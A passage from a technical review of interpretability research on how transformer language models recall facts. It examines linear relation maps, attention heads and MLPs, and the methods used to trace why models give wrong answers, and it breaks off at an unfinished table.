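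If a pretrained model also holds a subject's attributes side by side, a separate linear map for each relation should be able to read them out. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps, mainly in GPT-J. For each relation $r$, they took everything the model does between the subject's vector $s$ in some middle layer and the final vector $o$ at the last position, and replaced it with

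$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ is a Jacobian, which describes how the final vector changes when the subject's vector changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W_r$ and the constant $b_r$ over eight example facts. The averaged matrix underestimates the size of the changes, so they multiplied it by a fixed factor $\beta$, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

The formula separates the two kinds of support in the invented table. The constant $b_r$ is the same for every subject, so it can favour only answers that suit the relation in general, while $W_r s$ adds support specific to this subject. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that without the extra factor, the constant dominates and the map returns much the same answer for every subject.

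Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including facts, common-sense associations and word forms, using only cases that the model answered correctly. They counted how often the linear map's top token matched the model's. In almost half of the relations, the two matched for over 60% of the subjects. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method matched more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly. The relations that failed most often had people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names to encode linearly in one layer, in which case the model would need a more complicated process to recall them.

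A map might match the model's answers without resembling anything the model does, so Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps to change answers. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". They inverted the map to calculate what to add to Davis's vector to get "guitar", the answer for Cat Stevens, and then checked whether the model gave that answer after the edit. Edits generally worked best for the relations whose maps also predicted well, with a correlation of 0.84. So at least for some relations, the model also uses the direction that the map reads.

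The maps depended on enrichment and did poorly when Hernandez and colleagues applied them to the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had added anything. For the sport that a person plays, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then abruptly failed. Hernandez and colleagues hypothesize that the later layers at the subject's last token switch to predicting the next word and drop the information about the subject.

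They also used the maps to look for attributes that never reach the output, a method they call the attribute lens. For example, they gave GPT-J the prompt "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley was a basketball player who studied at Princeton and later became a senator. The maps for sports and universities both gave high-scoring attributes from the same set of vectors, although the prompt mentioned neither.

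Their largest test used two kinds of prompts designed to make the model repeat a falsehood. One kind stated the falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and the other stated it once and added an instruction to repeat it exactly. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in only 2% to 3% of 11,891 prompts of each kind. The attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of the repeated cases and 63% of the instructed ones, and among its top three in 71% and 78%. So the subject's vector often still contained the correct attribute when the model output another one. These errors differ from extraction failures like the Chicago example because the wrong answer came from the prompt, not from what the model had learned about the subject.

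Newer models show a similar linear structure. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to map a subject's vector directly to the answer's unembedding row. Over 42 relations, they found a linear signal for people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages in all five models. On a separate set of Wikipedia and Wikidata facts the models had learned, the best layer's probes put the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The probes show that the information is present but, unlike the edits by Hernandez and colleagues, don't show that the model responds to it.

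Rohweder and colleagues investigated why the method works much better for some relations than others. When they repeated it on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, the linear map agreed with the model's own answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5% of the time for a person's father. To test whether they could predict such differences without looking at the relation, they used the neutral prompt "{} is known for" to build a readout for each type of subject, which they call the entity lens. They then measured how highly it ranked the model's answer to each specific question.

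Across 28 relations, the lens's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the success of the linear maps. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when Rohweder and colleagues left out each type of subject in turn. They conclude that a relation is linearly readable largely to the extent that its answer is already prominent in the subject's vector before the model processes any question.

Researchers measured how prominent an attribute is by letting the model write freely about each subject and checking whether the text contained the answer. A city's country came up 96% of the time, a country's capital 29% and a person's father 11%. The size of the answer set also matters. A name's gender is readable, although nobody is known for it, because there are only two options. But the maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives did even worse than the lens predicted, since nearly every subject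 has a different answer.

These results concern agreement with the model's own answer, right or wrong, and Rohweder and colleagues used some of the same subjects to tune and score each map. They also found cases where the model confuses an obscure actor with something better known that shares the surname. The model then gives an attribute of the wrong subject, which the prediction about $S$ and $R$ doesn't cover.

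If Obama's vector promotes Chicago strongly and his birthplace, Honolulu, only weakly, the parts of the model that respond to "was born in" would probably need to boost Honolulu more for it to win. This is also an inference, because this study's relations for people don't include a test of one true city against another.

### How the question's information is spread over heads

A head's matrices are the same for every question, so no single head can act as a different linear map for each relation. The single map that Hernandez and colleagues measured for "plays the instrument" must combine many heads, each with its own attention weights, and the MLPs that process their outputs.

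Popovič and Färber provide some evidence that the heads' separate contributions matter. When their five-relation classifier used the attention layer's combined state instead of each head's separate output, its accuracy fell from about 90% to between 75% and 87%, with the largest drop in Qwen3-4B. Adding the heads' outputs seems to obscure some information about which question the model is answering.

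The classifier chose among 16 relations, and its success varied widely between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for the constellation that a star belongs to but only 40% for "part of". Popovič and Färber found that it was more precise for relations with fewer possible answers in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and when its signal came from fewer heads. They measured the second factor by counting how many heads it took to account for 95% of the total contribution to the classifier's decision. They report that the number of possible answers also predicts how concentrated the signal is.

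The concentration is a property of the trained classifier, as Popovič and Färber stress. The model may use heads that the classifier ignores, so it doesn't necessarily have a few dedicated heads for narrow questions and spread broad ones over many. The correlations also have other possible explanations. For instance, examples of the same relation were easier to classify when they used similar words, although the researchers found that only 5% to 8% of the classifier's errors clearly followed such wording.

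Popovič and Färber also found that their classifier was less precise for relations whose subjects and objects tend to have several other connections. They suggest that the model may represent several of these connections at once, in overlapping directions, which would make them harder to tell apart. Obama, for example, lived, worked and began his political career in Chicago. If overlapping connections also interfere with the model's own selection, the answer to a question about one connection could receive support from another. They note that the model may still select the correct object later on, even when a linear classifier can't separate the relations.

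### When the extraction route forms in training

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed recall from the start of training. They trained an eight-layer model with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and a current city. They varied the wording of the biographies and tested the model on each person with wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating text.

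The model learned in three phases. It first learned, very quickly, how common the values of each attribute were, such as which cities people tend to be born in. Its performance then plateaued for a long time. This plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data and was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The model began to learn facts about individuals, such as who was born where, only after the plateau.

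The extraction route formed during the plateau. To show this, Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at different points in training, then trained a second model from scratch and made it use the saved patterns throughout. The second model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the first model's plateau. When it used patterns from very early in training, it learned more slowly than with patterns from an untrained model. At that early stage, the first model attended mostly to the words that state the attribute type and little to the name. Its attention to the name, at the position where it had to predict the attribute, rose through the plateau.

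Their explanation is that the model learns facts through the same route it uses to recall them. In training, the prediction error passes backwards through the network. Until the last position attends to the person's name, little of that error reaches the name's tokens, where the MLPs need to learn the facts. So the model learns to read from the name's tokens before they hold much information about the person, which is consistent with the finding by Ou and colleagues that extraction develops before enrichment.

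This order may help explain one kind of error. As soon as the model learned facts about the people in its training data, it also started giving confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. The extraction route was in place, but those people's vectors could not contain the right answer, so these errors are enrichment failures under the definitions used here.

Zucchet and colleagues saw something similar when they trained the finished model further on facts about new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost many of the facts it had learned about the original people, but its attention patterns barely changed. A small network with no attention layers lost facts in the same way, so they concluded that the new facts had mainly corrupted the memories stored in the MLPs.

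The invented people have both a birthplace and a current city, so a model could confuse the two, as it would if it gave Chicago as Obama's birthplace. The study mainly measures loss and accuracy, which don't show how often a wrong birthplace was the person's current city.

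## What shows that some errors arise after the subject was enriched correctly?

Hernandez and colleagues often found the true answer in GPT-J's vector for a subject while the model output a false one, but they had put the false answer in the prompt. Showing an extraction failure like the Chicago example requires questions that a model gets wrong without being given a false answer, and evidence that the right answer was available at the subject's token. The main evidence of this kind comes from Yu and colleagues.

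### Collecting the errors

The roughly 80,000 queries come from ParaRel, a data set that phrases each fact in several ways as a sentence to complete. They cover only relations in which each subject has one answer, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters. The 12 relations listed have only about 9,500 entries in total, so each fact probably appears in about eight wordings, and one confusion can count as several errors.

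They tested three open models: the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 (2023), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and GPT-J (2021). They took a model's most probable capitalised token as its answer and counted it as wrong if the true answer didn't begin with that token. They dropped any query where none of the model's 50 most probable tokens was capitalised. This left 50,682 queries for Llama-2, which got about half of them wrong. Pythia had 41,387 queries and GPT-J had 32,477, and each got about three quarters wrong.

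Restricting answers to capitalised tokens excludes words such as "the", but still allows tokens that answer a different question. Llama-2 completed "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April", but the data set's answer is Ukraine. A model also gave "December" as the place where the group Mountain City Four was formed. Yu and colleagues treat such answers as signs that the model knows little about the subject. But "formed in" can also introduce a date, so a month is a natural completion even for a well-known group.

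In one of their examples of an extraction failure, the model's answer was correct. Llama-2 completed "Vladmir Nabokov was born in" with "Russia", and Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, but the data set gives Germany as the true answer. Of the three extraction failures they list, the closest to the Obama example is "Darrell Nulisch originates from", for which Llama-2 gave Chicago instead of Dallas. They say that in many extraction failures the model seems to ignore the relation and names something closely associated with the subject, or even the subject itself.

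### Reading the subject and the last position

Yu and colleagues used the 1% rule described earlier to sort the errors by whether the true answer appeared in the MLP outputs at the subject. By this rule, most errors in Llama-2 and Pythia are extraction failures, but most in GPT-J are not. Because a token can pass at any layer, some will pass by luck.

They then looked at what attention writes at the last position. For each query, they took the 100 tokens that the MLPs at the subject favoured most, other than the true answer, and treated them as competing attributes. They measured how far the attention output of layer $\ell$ raised the true answer $o$ above the average of these competitors:

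$$I_a^{\ell}(o) = a_{\text{last}}^{\ell}\cdot\Bigl(u_o - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{o'} u_{o'}\Bigr)$$

Here $a_{\text{last}}^{\ell}$ is the layer's attention output at the last position, and $u_o$ and $u_{o'}$ are the unembedding rows of the true answer and of each competitor. A high value means that the attention output raises the true answer more than the competitors that the MLPs retrieved for the subject.

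In correct answers and in extraction failures, the early and middle MLPs added a lot of information about the true answer to the subject's representation. They added much less in enrichment failures. Attention separated the true answer from competing answers well when the model was right, but poorly in both kinds of error.

The first result follows largely from the sorting rule, because Yu and colleagues defined the groups by how highly the MLPs ranked the true answer. The attention result doesn't follow from the rule, but some gap was likely anyway because the attention outputs are part of the sum that gives the final logit. When the model answers wrongly, they should on average contribute less to the correct answer's logit.

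The measure also can't detect the kind of error in the Chicago example. Suppose attention adds 4 to the logit of Honolulu, 5 to Chicago and nothing to the other 99 competitors. Honolulu is then 3.95 above the average competitor. If attention adds only 1 to Chicago, Honolulu wins, but its lead over the average is almost the same, at 3.99. The low values that Yu and colleagues found therefore point to a different problem, in which attention writes too little of the right answer. Those values are averages over thousands of errors, so some errors may still look like the Chicago example.

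The first preprint of this work, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (2024), gives a partial check on the circularity, because Yu, Cao and colleagues sorted errors there by patching instead of by reading the MLPs. They called an error early-site if outputs in the lower half of the network, measured at the subject's first token, had a larger effect on it than outputs in the upper half, measured at the last position. Otherwise they called it late-site. When they then read the MLP outputs, the lower MLPs wrote about as much of the true answer in late-site errors as in correct answers, and much less in early-site errors. So in Llama-2, errors that patching traced to the upper layers tended to have well-enriched subjects, although the definition did not require it.

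In the same preprint, Yu and colleagues examined Pythia-1.4B at 32 saved stages of training, grouping queries by whether the finished model answered them correctly. During roughly the first half of training, the lower MLPs learned to favour the true answer for late-site errors, much as they did for facts the finished model answered correctly. The upper attention layers learned to favour the true answer only for the correctly answered facts, and they began doing so only after the lower MLPs had matured.

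This need not contradict the finding by Zucchet and colleagues that the extraction route forms before the model learns individual facts, because the two studies measured different things. Zucchet and colleagues looked at where attention reads, which can settle early. Yu and colleagues measured how much of the right answer attention writes, which has to stay low until the subject's vector contains the answer.

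### The patching test

To find out which outputs affect the error, Yu and colleagues ran each query three times. In the first run they gave the model the query $u$, saved its internal outputs, and measured how strongly it preferred its wrong answer $o'$ to the true answer $o$:

$$y = \log\frac{p(o'\mid u)}{p(o\mid u)}$$

This ratio is positive for any error. In the second run, they added random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens and kept only noise that made the model more truthful. The ratio in this run is $y'$. In the third run, they swapped one output between the first two runs and measured the ratio again, as $y''$. They did this at each layer for the MLP output at the subject's last token and for the attention output at the last position.

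In enrichment failures, the outputs with large effects came mostly from lower-layer MLPs at the subject, while in extraction failures they came mostly from upper-layer attention at the last position. The sorting rule uses only the rank of the true answer, so it doesn't guarantee this difference. The wrong answers in the two groups therefore seem to depend on different parts of the network.

It is less clear what the effects mean, because the description of the test is inconsistent in two places. The first is the rule for choosing noise. The main text says that Yu and colleagues kept noise with $y' < 1$, and that the model then ranks the true answer above the wrong one. But this is true only when $y'$ is below 0, so the rule also admits noise under which the model still ranks the wrong answer higher.

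The appendix gives a third rule, which keeps any noise that lowers the ratio. About 71% of the noise samples did, and these lowered it from 11.7 to 2.3 on average. The main text's filter keeps only values below 1, which can't average 2.3, so the appendix must describe a different filter. The first preprint gives the same rule as the appendix. Even with this noise, the wrong answer was about ten times as probable as the right one on average, so the second run was less wrong but usually not truthful.

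The second problem is that Yu and colleagues describe the exchange in two opposite directions. The numbered steps are to keep the noisy query and insert an output from the original run, which should bring the error back. The next paragraph describes replacing an output in the original run with one from the truthful run, which should make the model more factual. Yu and colleagues define the effect as $y'' - y$ and call it the decrease in error.

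That formula fits neither description. If an original output is inserted into the noisy run, the natural comparison is with the noisy run, so the effect should be $y'' - y'$. If a noisy output is inserted into the original run, a decrease in error makes $y'' - y$ negative, but the colour scales of Yu and colleagues' heat maps start at zero and go up. In the first preprint, they inserted the original output into the noisy run and subtracted the noisy run's ratio. This gives positive numbers when the error returns, so they probably did the same for the published version.

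The published version, from November 2024, still contains both problems. Putting a noisy output into the original run would test whether a change to attention can reduce the error, while putting an original output into the noisy run tests whether attention carries the information that produces the error. The layer pattern may well hold in either direction, but the conclusion depends on which one was used. If the second was used, the result doesn't support the paper's claim that fixing these outputs would make the model more factual.

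Even the second result needs a comparison with correct answers, which the patching test lacks. Geva and colleagues showed that attention in the later layers also carries correct answers to the last position, so it should matter whenever an answer depends on the subject, right or wrong. The patching shows that these errors use the normal route for recall, but not that attention did anything abnormal.

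The effects are also modest. The heat map scales reach at most about 1.5, while noise lowered the ratio by 9.4 on average, so no single layer's output seems to account for more than about a sixth of the change. That fits the additive account, in which many components each contribute a little. The published test also left out the MLPs at the last position, which the first preprint had named as another source of late-site errors.

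### Associations, robustness and uncertainty

Yu and colleagues worried that the two types might exist only in their internal measurements, so they compared features that don't depend on the layers. They measured association strength as the dot product of the input vectors of the subject and an answer. These vectors are fixed before the first layer, so the dot product measures how closely the model links the two names in general, not what the subject's vector contains after enrichment. Robustness is the share of noise samples that fail to make the model prefer the true answer. Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens.

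The table compares the published averages over the three models with those in the first preprint, which cover only Llama-2 and use the patching-based groups.

| Feature | Enrichment failures, published | Extraction failures, published | Early-site errors, first preprint | Late-site errors, first preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with the true answer | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Association with the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 2.03 |
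| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Uncertainty | 4.54 | 4.76 | 4.39 | 4.17 |

The third inconsistency is in the last row. Both versions say that the model is less certain in enrichment failures. The first preprint's figures support this, but in the published table the extraction failures have the higher entropy. Yu and colleagues probably kept the wording from the first preprint after changing the models and the definition of the groups. The difference is small in both versions, and neither gives the spread around the averages, so uncertainty is not a reliable way to tell the two types apart.

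The association figures are consistent between versions. In extraction failures, the subject is more strongly linked to the wrong answer (1.69) than to the true one (1.17). Yu and colleagues conclude that the model fails to offset its prior tendency to give the wrong answer when it sees the subject. The Chicago example would fit this explanation. But the subject is also more strongly linked to the wrong answer in enrichment failures (0.81 versus 0.47), and the gap there is proportionally larger. The clearer difference is that both associations are stronger in extraction failures, as one would expect if these errors involve subjects the model knows more about.

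Extraction failures and enrichment failures differ most in robustness. Adding noise to the subject made the model prefer the true answer in 55% of attempts for extraction failures but only 14% for enrichment failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that in an extraction failure the model has already retrieved the right answer and is "one step away" from picking it out.

Another possible explanation is that noise on the subject's tokens removes information about who the subject is. If Llama-2 ranks Chicago above Dallas only because of what it has learned about Nulisch, removing that information would make the two cities about equally likely, and Dallas would rank higher about half the time, which is close to the observed 55%. An answer such as "April" suits the sentence whatever the subject is, so noise on the subject would rarely displace it. If this explanation is right, the measure still separates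 errors that come from the subject from errors that don't, but it doesn't show that the model was close to the right answer.

The average ratio of 11.7 also suggests that many errors were not close. If the logarithms are natural, that means the wrong answer was about 120,000 times as probable as the right one. In the invented Obama example, the ratio was 1. The appendix doesn't give a separate average for each type of error, so the extraction failures may have had much smaller ratios.

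Yu and colleagues also tried to correct such errors by fine-tuning a model to favour the right answer in the MLP and attention outputs of layers 20 to 25, and to reduce support for the wrong answer in the attention outputs. Llama-2 then correctly answered 47.6% of reworded questions that it had previously got wrong, taken from a set of Google searches, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The training supplied the right answers, so the gain doesn't show that the model already had them.

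### A single head and Malaysia's currency

Yu and colleagues read and patched the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so their results can't show which head copied the wrong attribute. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe one error at the level of individual heads in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model, but also used GPT-2 large and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA.

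Their method looks for a circuit, the small part of the network that a model needs to recall a kind of fact. They set each connection between heads, MLPs, input and output to zero in turn. If the log-probability of the right answer falls by less than a small threshold, they leave that connection out of the circuit. They use the logit lens to see what each remaining component writes.

For the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", Yao and colleagues found that both the right token, "Ringgit", and the wrong one, "Malaysian", had built up before layer 15. Then L15H10, a head that copies information from the subject to the last position, extracted "Malaysian". "Ringgit" moved up the ranking again in layers 20 to 22 but did not reach the top. They hypothesize that two circuits, one for each answer, may compete in such cases.

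This resembles the misfiring subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8b, except that here the model gave the head's token as its answer. But it is weak evidence of an extraction failure, because "Malaysian" is an adjective, not another currency, and could be the start of "Malaysian ringgit", which would be right. A score based only on the first token can't distinguish that correct answer from an error.

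The Malaysia case also lacks a causal test of L15H10. Yao and colleagues describe what the head writes but don't report whether the model answers "Ringgit" without it. They did remove heads for a prompt the model answers correctly, "The official language of France is". Removing a head that copies from the subject made Italian, English and Spanish more probable, and removing a relation head made words such as "a" and "that" more probable.

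Other results from Yao and colleagues also suggest that a wrong answer can hide a right one. They built each circuit from facts that GPT-2 medium knew, then ran the circuit alone on other facts about the same relation. For the languages of countries, the right answer was among the full model's top ten tokens 16% of the time and among the circuit's top ten 75% of the time. They think noise from other components may have made the full model less accurate.

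This could mean that the rest of the network was suppressing answers that the circuit had recalled. But a circuit that raised the scores of all common languages would also do better on this measure, even if it had recalled nothing about the country. The effect was also inconsistent across relations. For the capitals of countries, both the full model and the circuit scored zero. For the colour inside a fruit, the score fell from 93% to 13%. Averaged over all 14 relations, the circuits scored 47% and the full model 44%.

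They also studied questions that a model answered wrongly on their own but correctly after seeing an example of the same kind of question with its answer. Several new heads then became important, and these attended mainly to the example. For people's occupations, removing these heads lowered the measured performance from 35.2 to 23.3, while removing random heads lowered it to 31.6. An example about one person doesn't contain another person's occupation, so the model must have stored the answer already. But the example comes before the subject in the prompt, so it could have improved the subject's enrichment as well as the extraction.

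### Later work on the same question

No one appears to have repeated Yu and colleagues' sorting and patching on models released in 2025 or 2026. Their results, like the Malaysia case, come from models released between 2019 and early 2024, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports the general idea by arguing that recall is the bottleneck in how accurately models answer from their own knowledge. This claim covers more than extraction failure. Recall can also fail during enrichment, when a model has stored a fact in its parameters but doesn't add it to the subject's vector.

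The one-layer models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on invented facts mostly erred by giving another fact about the same subject. The researchers also looked for correct answers to the same question about a different subject with a similar vector, and for wrong answers whose vectors were close to the right answer's. For vectors of length 24 to 48, the three kinds of error together made up 84% to 89% of all errors, and the last two added only a few percentage points.

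The closest follow-up is *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which studies errors such as naming the wrong city as someone's birthplace. It examines whether the right answer is missing from the computation or present but too weak when the model produces its output. A model may answer a question correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another, so the researchers pair every failing prompt with a successful one about the same subject, relation and answer. They can then transfer internal states from the successful prompt to the failing one.

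This addresses a weakness in the earlier patching test, where the comparison run was the same query with noise added and the model's answer was usually still wrong. Here the comparison run is one in which the model recalled the fact. The researchers also used three different methods to measure how readable the right answer was, and compared the results with a randomised control, which the 1% rule lacks.

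*On the Tip of the Tongue* attributes one kind of factual error to the model selecting its first answer token by too small a margin. Heads and MLPs produce that margin together, so a small margin doesn't by itself implicate a particular attention head. The paper also allows for failures that setting the answer in a specified way can't repair. The researchers checked the effect of their interventions on the whole generated answer, because a model can recover the right first token and still give a wrong answer.

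## Are attention heads the component at fault?

Most of the evidence so far points to attention heads. Subject heads in Pythia-2.8b copy the same attributes whatever the question, and Yu and colleagues used patching to link extraction failures to attention in the upper layers. But the MLPs at the last position also raise the logits of every answer of the right type, and the final layers can lower the logit of an answer that was ahead. Blaming the heads for an answer like Chicago could mean that they carry the wrong attribute, that they select it, or that they cause the error.

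### Carrying, choosing and causing

An attention head carries the wrong attribute if its output at the last position raises the logit of the wrong answer, Chicago. Direct logit attribution can show this, but heads also raise Chicago's logit when the model answers correctly.

The heads are responsible for the wrong attribute if Chicago's lead over Honolulu comes from them. In the invented example, the heads together contributed 1 to that lead and the MLPs contributed 0, so the heads were responsible. Suppose instead that the heads reduced Chicago's lead by 0.5 and the MLPs increased it by 1.5. Chicago would win by the same margin and the heads would still extract it, but the MLPs would be responsible for the error.

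Heads cause the error if replacing their output with their output from a successful run makes the model answer Honolulu. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) applies this kind of test to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers copy one head's output from a clean run into a run where the inputs conflict, then measure how strongly the model still prefers the hallucinated object to the real one. The head was driving the error if this preference falls and counteracting it if the preference rises. For the Obama question, the clean run could use another wording that the model answers with Honolulu.

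Even if replacing a head's output corrects the answer, the fault may not have begun in that head. The head may have written Chicago because an earlier layer gave it a poor representation of the subject or the question, which it then processed normally.

### The same fact in two wordings

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, collected pairs of prompts that would suit such a test, although they used them differently. They wrote several wordings for each relation in CounterFact, gave the resulting prompts (more than 30,000) to Llama-2-7B-chat, and looked for facts that the model got right in one wording and wrong in another. The model must have stored these facts, since it answered correctly with one wording.

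For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. Given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued "not clear from the provided biographical information". The study counts this as an error, but it isn't a rival attribute like Chicago. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 errors by hand and found that only 53% named a wrong entity, while 19% expressed uncertainty and 28% were irrelevant text. These proportions hardly changed with the subject's popularity, estimated from Wikipedia page views.

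They used the logit lens to track the right and wrong answers through the layers at the last position. For each relation, they found which layer, among those before the output, had a token ranked first most often, then averaged these peak rates over the relations.

| Token followed | Ranked first | Ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, when the model is right | 78% | 93% |
| Right answer, when the model is wrong | 31% | 57% |
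| Wrong answer, when the model is wrong | 68% | 93% |

In nearly a third of the failures, the right answer was already ahead at the last position but lost its lead in later layers, so these errors are late suppression rather than extraction failure. The true share may be higher, because the figure is based on only one layer per relation and different prompts may peak at different layers.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that in most of the other failures the model never extracted the fact. The heads could be at fault, but so could an earlier part of the model. The researchers read only the last position, because the lens showed little of the answer at earlier tokens, so they can't say whether the subject's vector contained the answer. Rewording a prompt can also change that vector if the words before the name differ, as they do in the two Barrow prompts.

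### The case against the MLPs

Jiang and colleagues projected each layer's attention output and MLP output at the last position onto the tokens they were tracking. When the model was right, attention and MLPs contributed about equally to the correct answer, mostly around layer 20 of 32. When it was wrong, layers around 20 still added some support for the correct answer, but the MLPs near the end suppressed it more strongly and did much to raise the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that MLPs affect wrong outputs more than attention does.

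They also ran an ablation on over 200 pairs of prompts, setting the attention or MLP output at one position and layer to zero and measuring the effect on the answer's probability. They expected this to support the projection, but the results they report are more about positions than modules. In the first half of the network, the subject's position mattered when the model was right but very little when it was wrong. After that, most of the effect came from the last position. The claim that MLPs contribute more to errors than attention does therefore rests mainly on the projection.

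The projection shows which modules wrote the final difference, so it is evidence about whether attention heads select the answer, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the error. An MLP at the last position processes what the attention heads have already written there, and it may raise the score of a wrong answer because the heads supplied too little of the right one.

Late MLPs also lower the scores of leading answers in normal operation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. Late MLPs often reduced the score of the most probable token, and reduced it less when the attention layers promoted it less. Some of the suppression that Jiang and colleagues found may be this ordinary behaviour. But they found stronger suppression in failures than in successes, which this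 behaviour alone wouldn't explain.

Another of their findings could mean that the heads aren't responsible for some errors. Using the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, they found that right answers mostly emerged around layer 20 and wrong answers well before it. They suggest that the model often produces a wrong answer without extraction, by making an early guess and keeping it until the end. But a word like "not" is a reasonable continuation of "It is" after almost any question, so a lens could pick it up early without any information about Barrow. The pattern may describe the vague answers better than the wrong entities, but Jiang and colleagues don't report the two groups separately.

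The curves differed regularly enough to detect errors. A simple classifier trained on how the output token's probability changed over the layers, as read by both lenses, was right 88% of the time for Llama-2-7B-chat and 82% to 88% for three other models of similar age. The test set was a random fifth of the curves, so it may have included reworded facts from the training set. The classifier's input is only the total at each layer, so it can't identify which component went wrong.

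### Why removing one head can mislead

Removing a head and seeing whether the answer changes is one way to test whether the head causes an error, but McGrath and colleagues found that this kind of test can badly understate what a component does. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output from unrelated prompts, the most probable token's logit fell by much less than the layer had been contributing. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which they called the Hydra effect, and the late MLPs reduced the logit by less than before. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the loss. Around layer 23 of 32, the MLPs accounted for almost all of the recovery.

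In the invented Obama example, the subject heads add 3 to Chicago's score and 1.5 to Honolulu's, and without them Honolulu would lead by 4 to 3.5. If later components restored 70% of what each city lost when the heads were removed, the scores would be 5.6 for Chicago and 5.05 for Honolulu. The model would still answer Chicago, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the subject heads were not at fault.

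*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the result to single heads and ordinary text. The paper defines self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in later layers across several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama.

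Part of the repair comes from the rescaling step before the final logits, which divides the last vector by a number proportional to its length. A head's output usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

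Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Direct logit attribution measures the head's effect as $x$. But when a researcher removes the head, the neuron no longer subtracts $0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A small number of neurons accounted for much of this cancellation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most, though which neurons did so varied with the prompt.

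Self-repair also varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes it restored almost nothing, and sometimes it overshot, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. If the model still answers Chicago without a given head, that single result is therefore weak evidence about whether that head contributed to the answer. This is less of a problem for finding which heads matter at all, because a few matter so much more than the others that partial repair doesn't hide them. Because of self-repair, Chughtai and colleagues removed only the direct effects of the Pythia heads.

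Rushing and Nanda advise against setting outputs to zero, the method Jiang and colleagues used, because it changes the vector's length more than other replacements do. In Pythia-160M, zeroing a head in the last attention layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping to raise it. This is another reason not to rely on the ablation of Llama-2-7B-chat. Neither study of compensation measured how much of it occurs in wrong answers, since McGrath and colleagues used facts the model gets right, and Rushing and Nanda followed the correct next token in general text.

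McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation makes responsibility hard to assign even in principle. The attention layer produces the effect in the intact model, but other parts of the network would have produced most of it without that layer. By the definition used here, heads can extract the wrong attribute without causing the error if other components would take over their role.

### Heads that interfere when the question is false

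The clearest causal evidence that particular heads are at fault comes from questions with a false premise. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama-2 why Albert Einstein received the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, although he won the 1921 prize. They took facts about prizes and films from Wikidata, kept those that the model could state when asked directly, and replaced the object in each with a wrong one. The 13-billion-parameter model answered every direct question about the films correctly, but its accuracy fell to 24% when the question contained the false premise.

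To find the heads responsible, they added a sentence asking the model to complete the true fact. They ran the question once as written and once with the false year replaced by a placeholder, "XX". Then they reran the original question with one head's output replaced by its output from the placeholder run and every other head held fixed. They measured how much the prediction changed. Holding the other heads fixed keeps later heads from compensating, which avoids part of the problem with simply removing a head.

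A few heads had far more influence than the rest. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they were mostly in layers 0 to 15. Yuan and colleagues examined two heads closely. Both attended mainly to tokens near their own position and little to the link between the false year and the subject.

They then set the output of these heads to zero at the tokens of the false object while the model answered.

| Model and questions | Heads restrained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
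|---|---|---|---|
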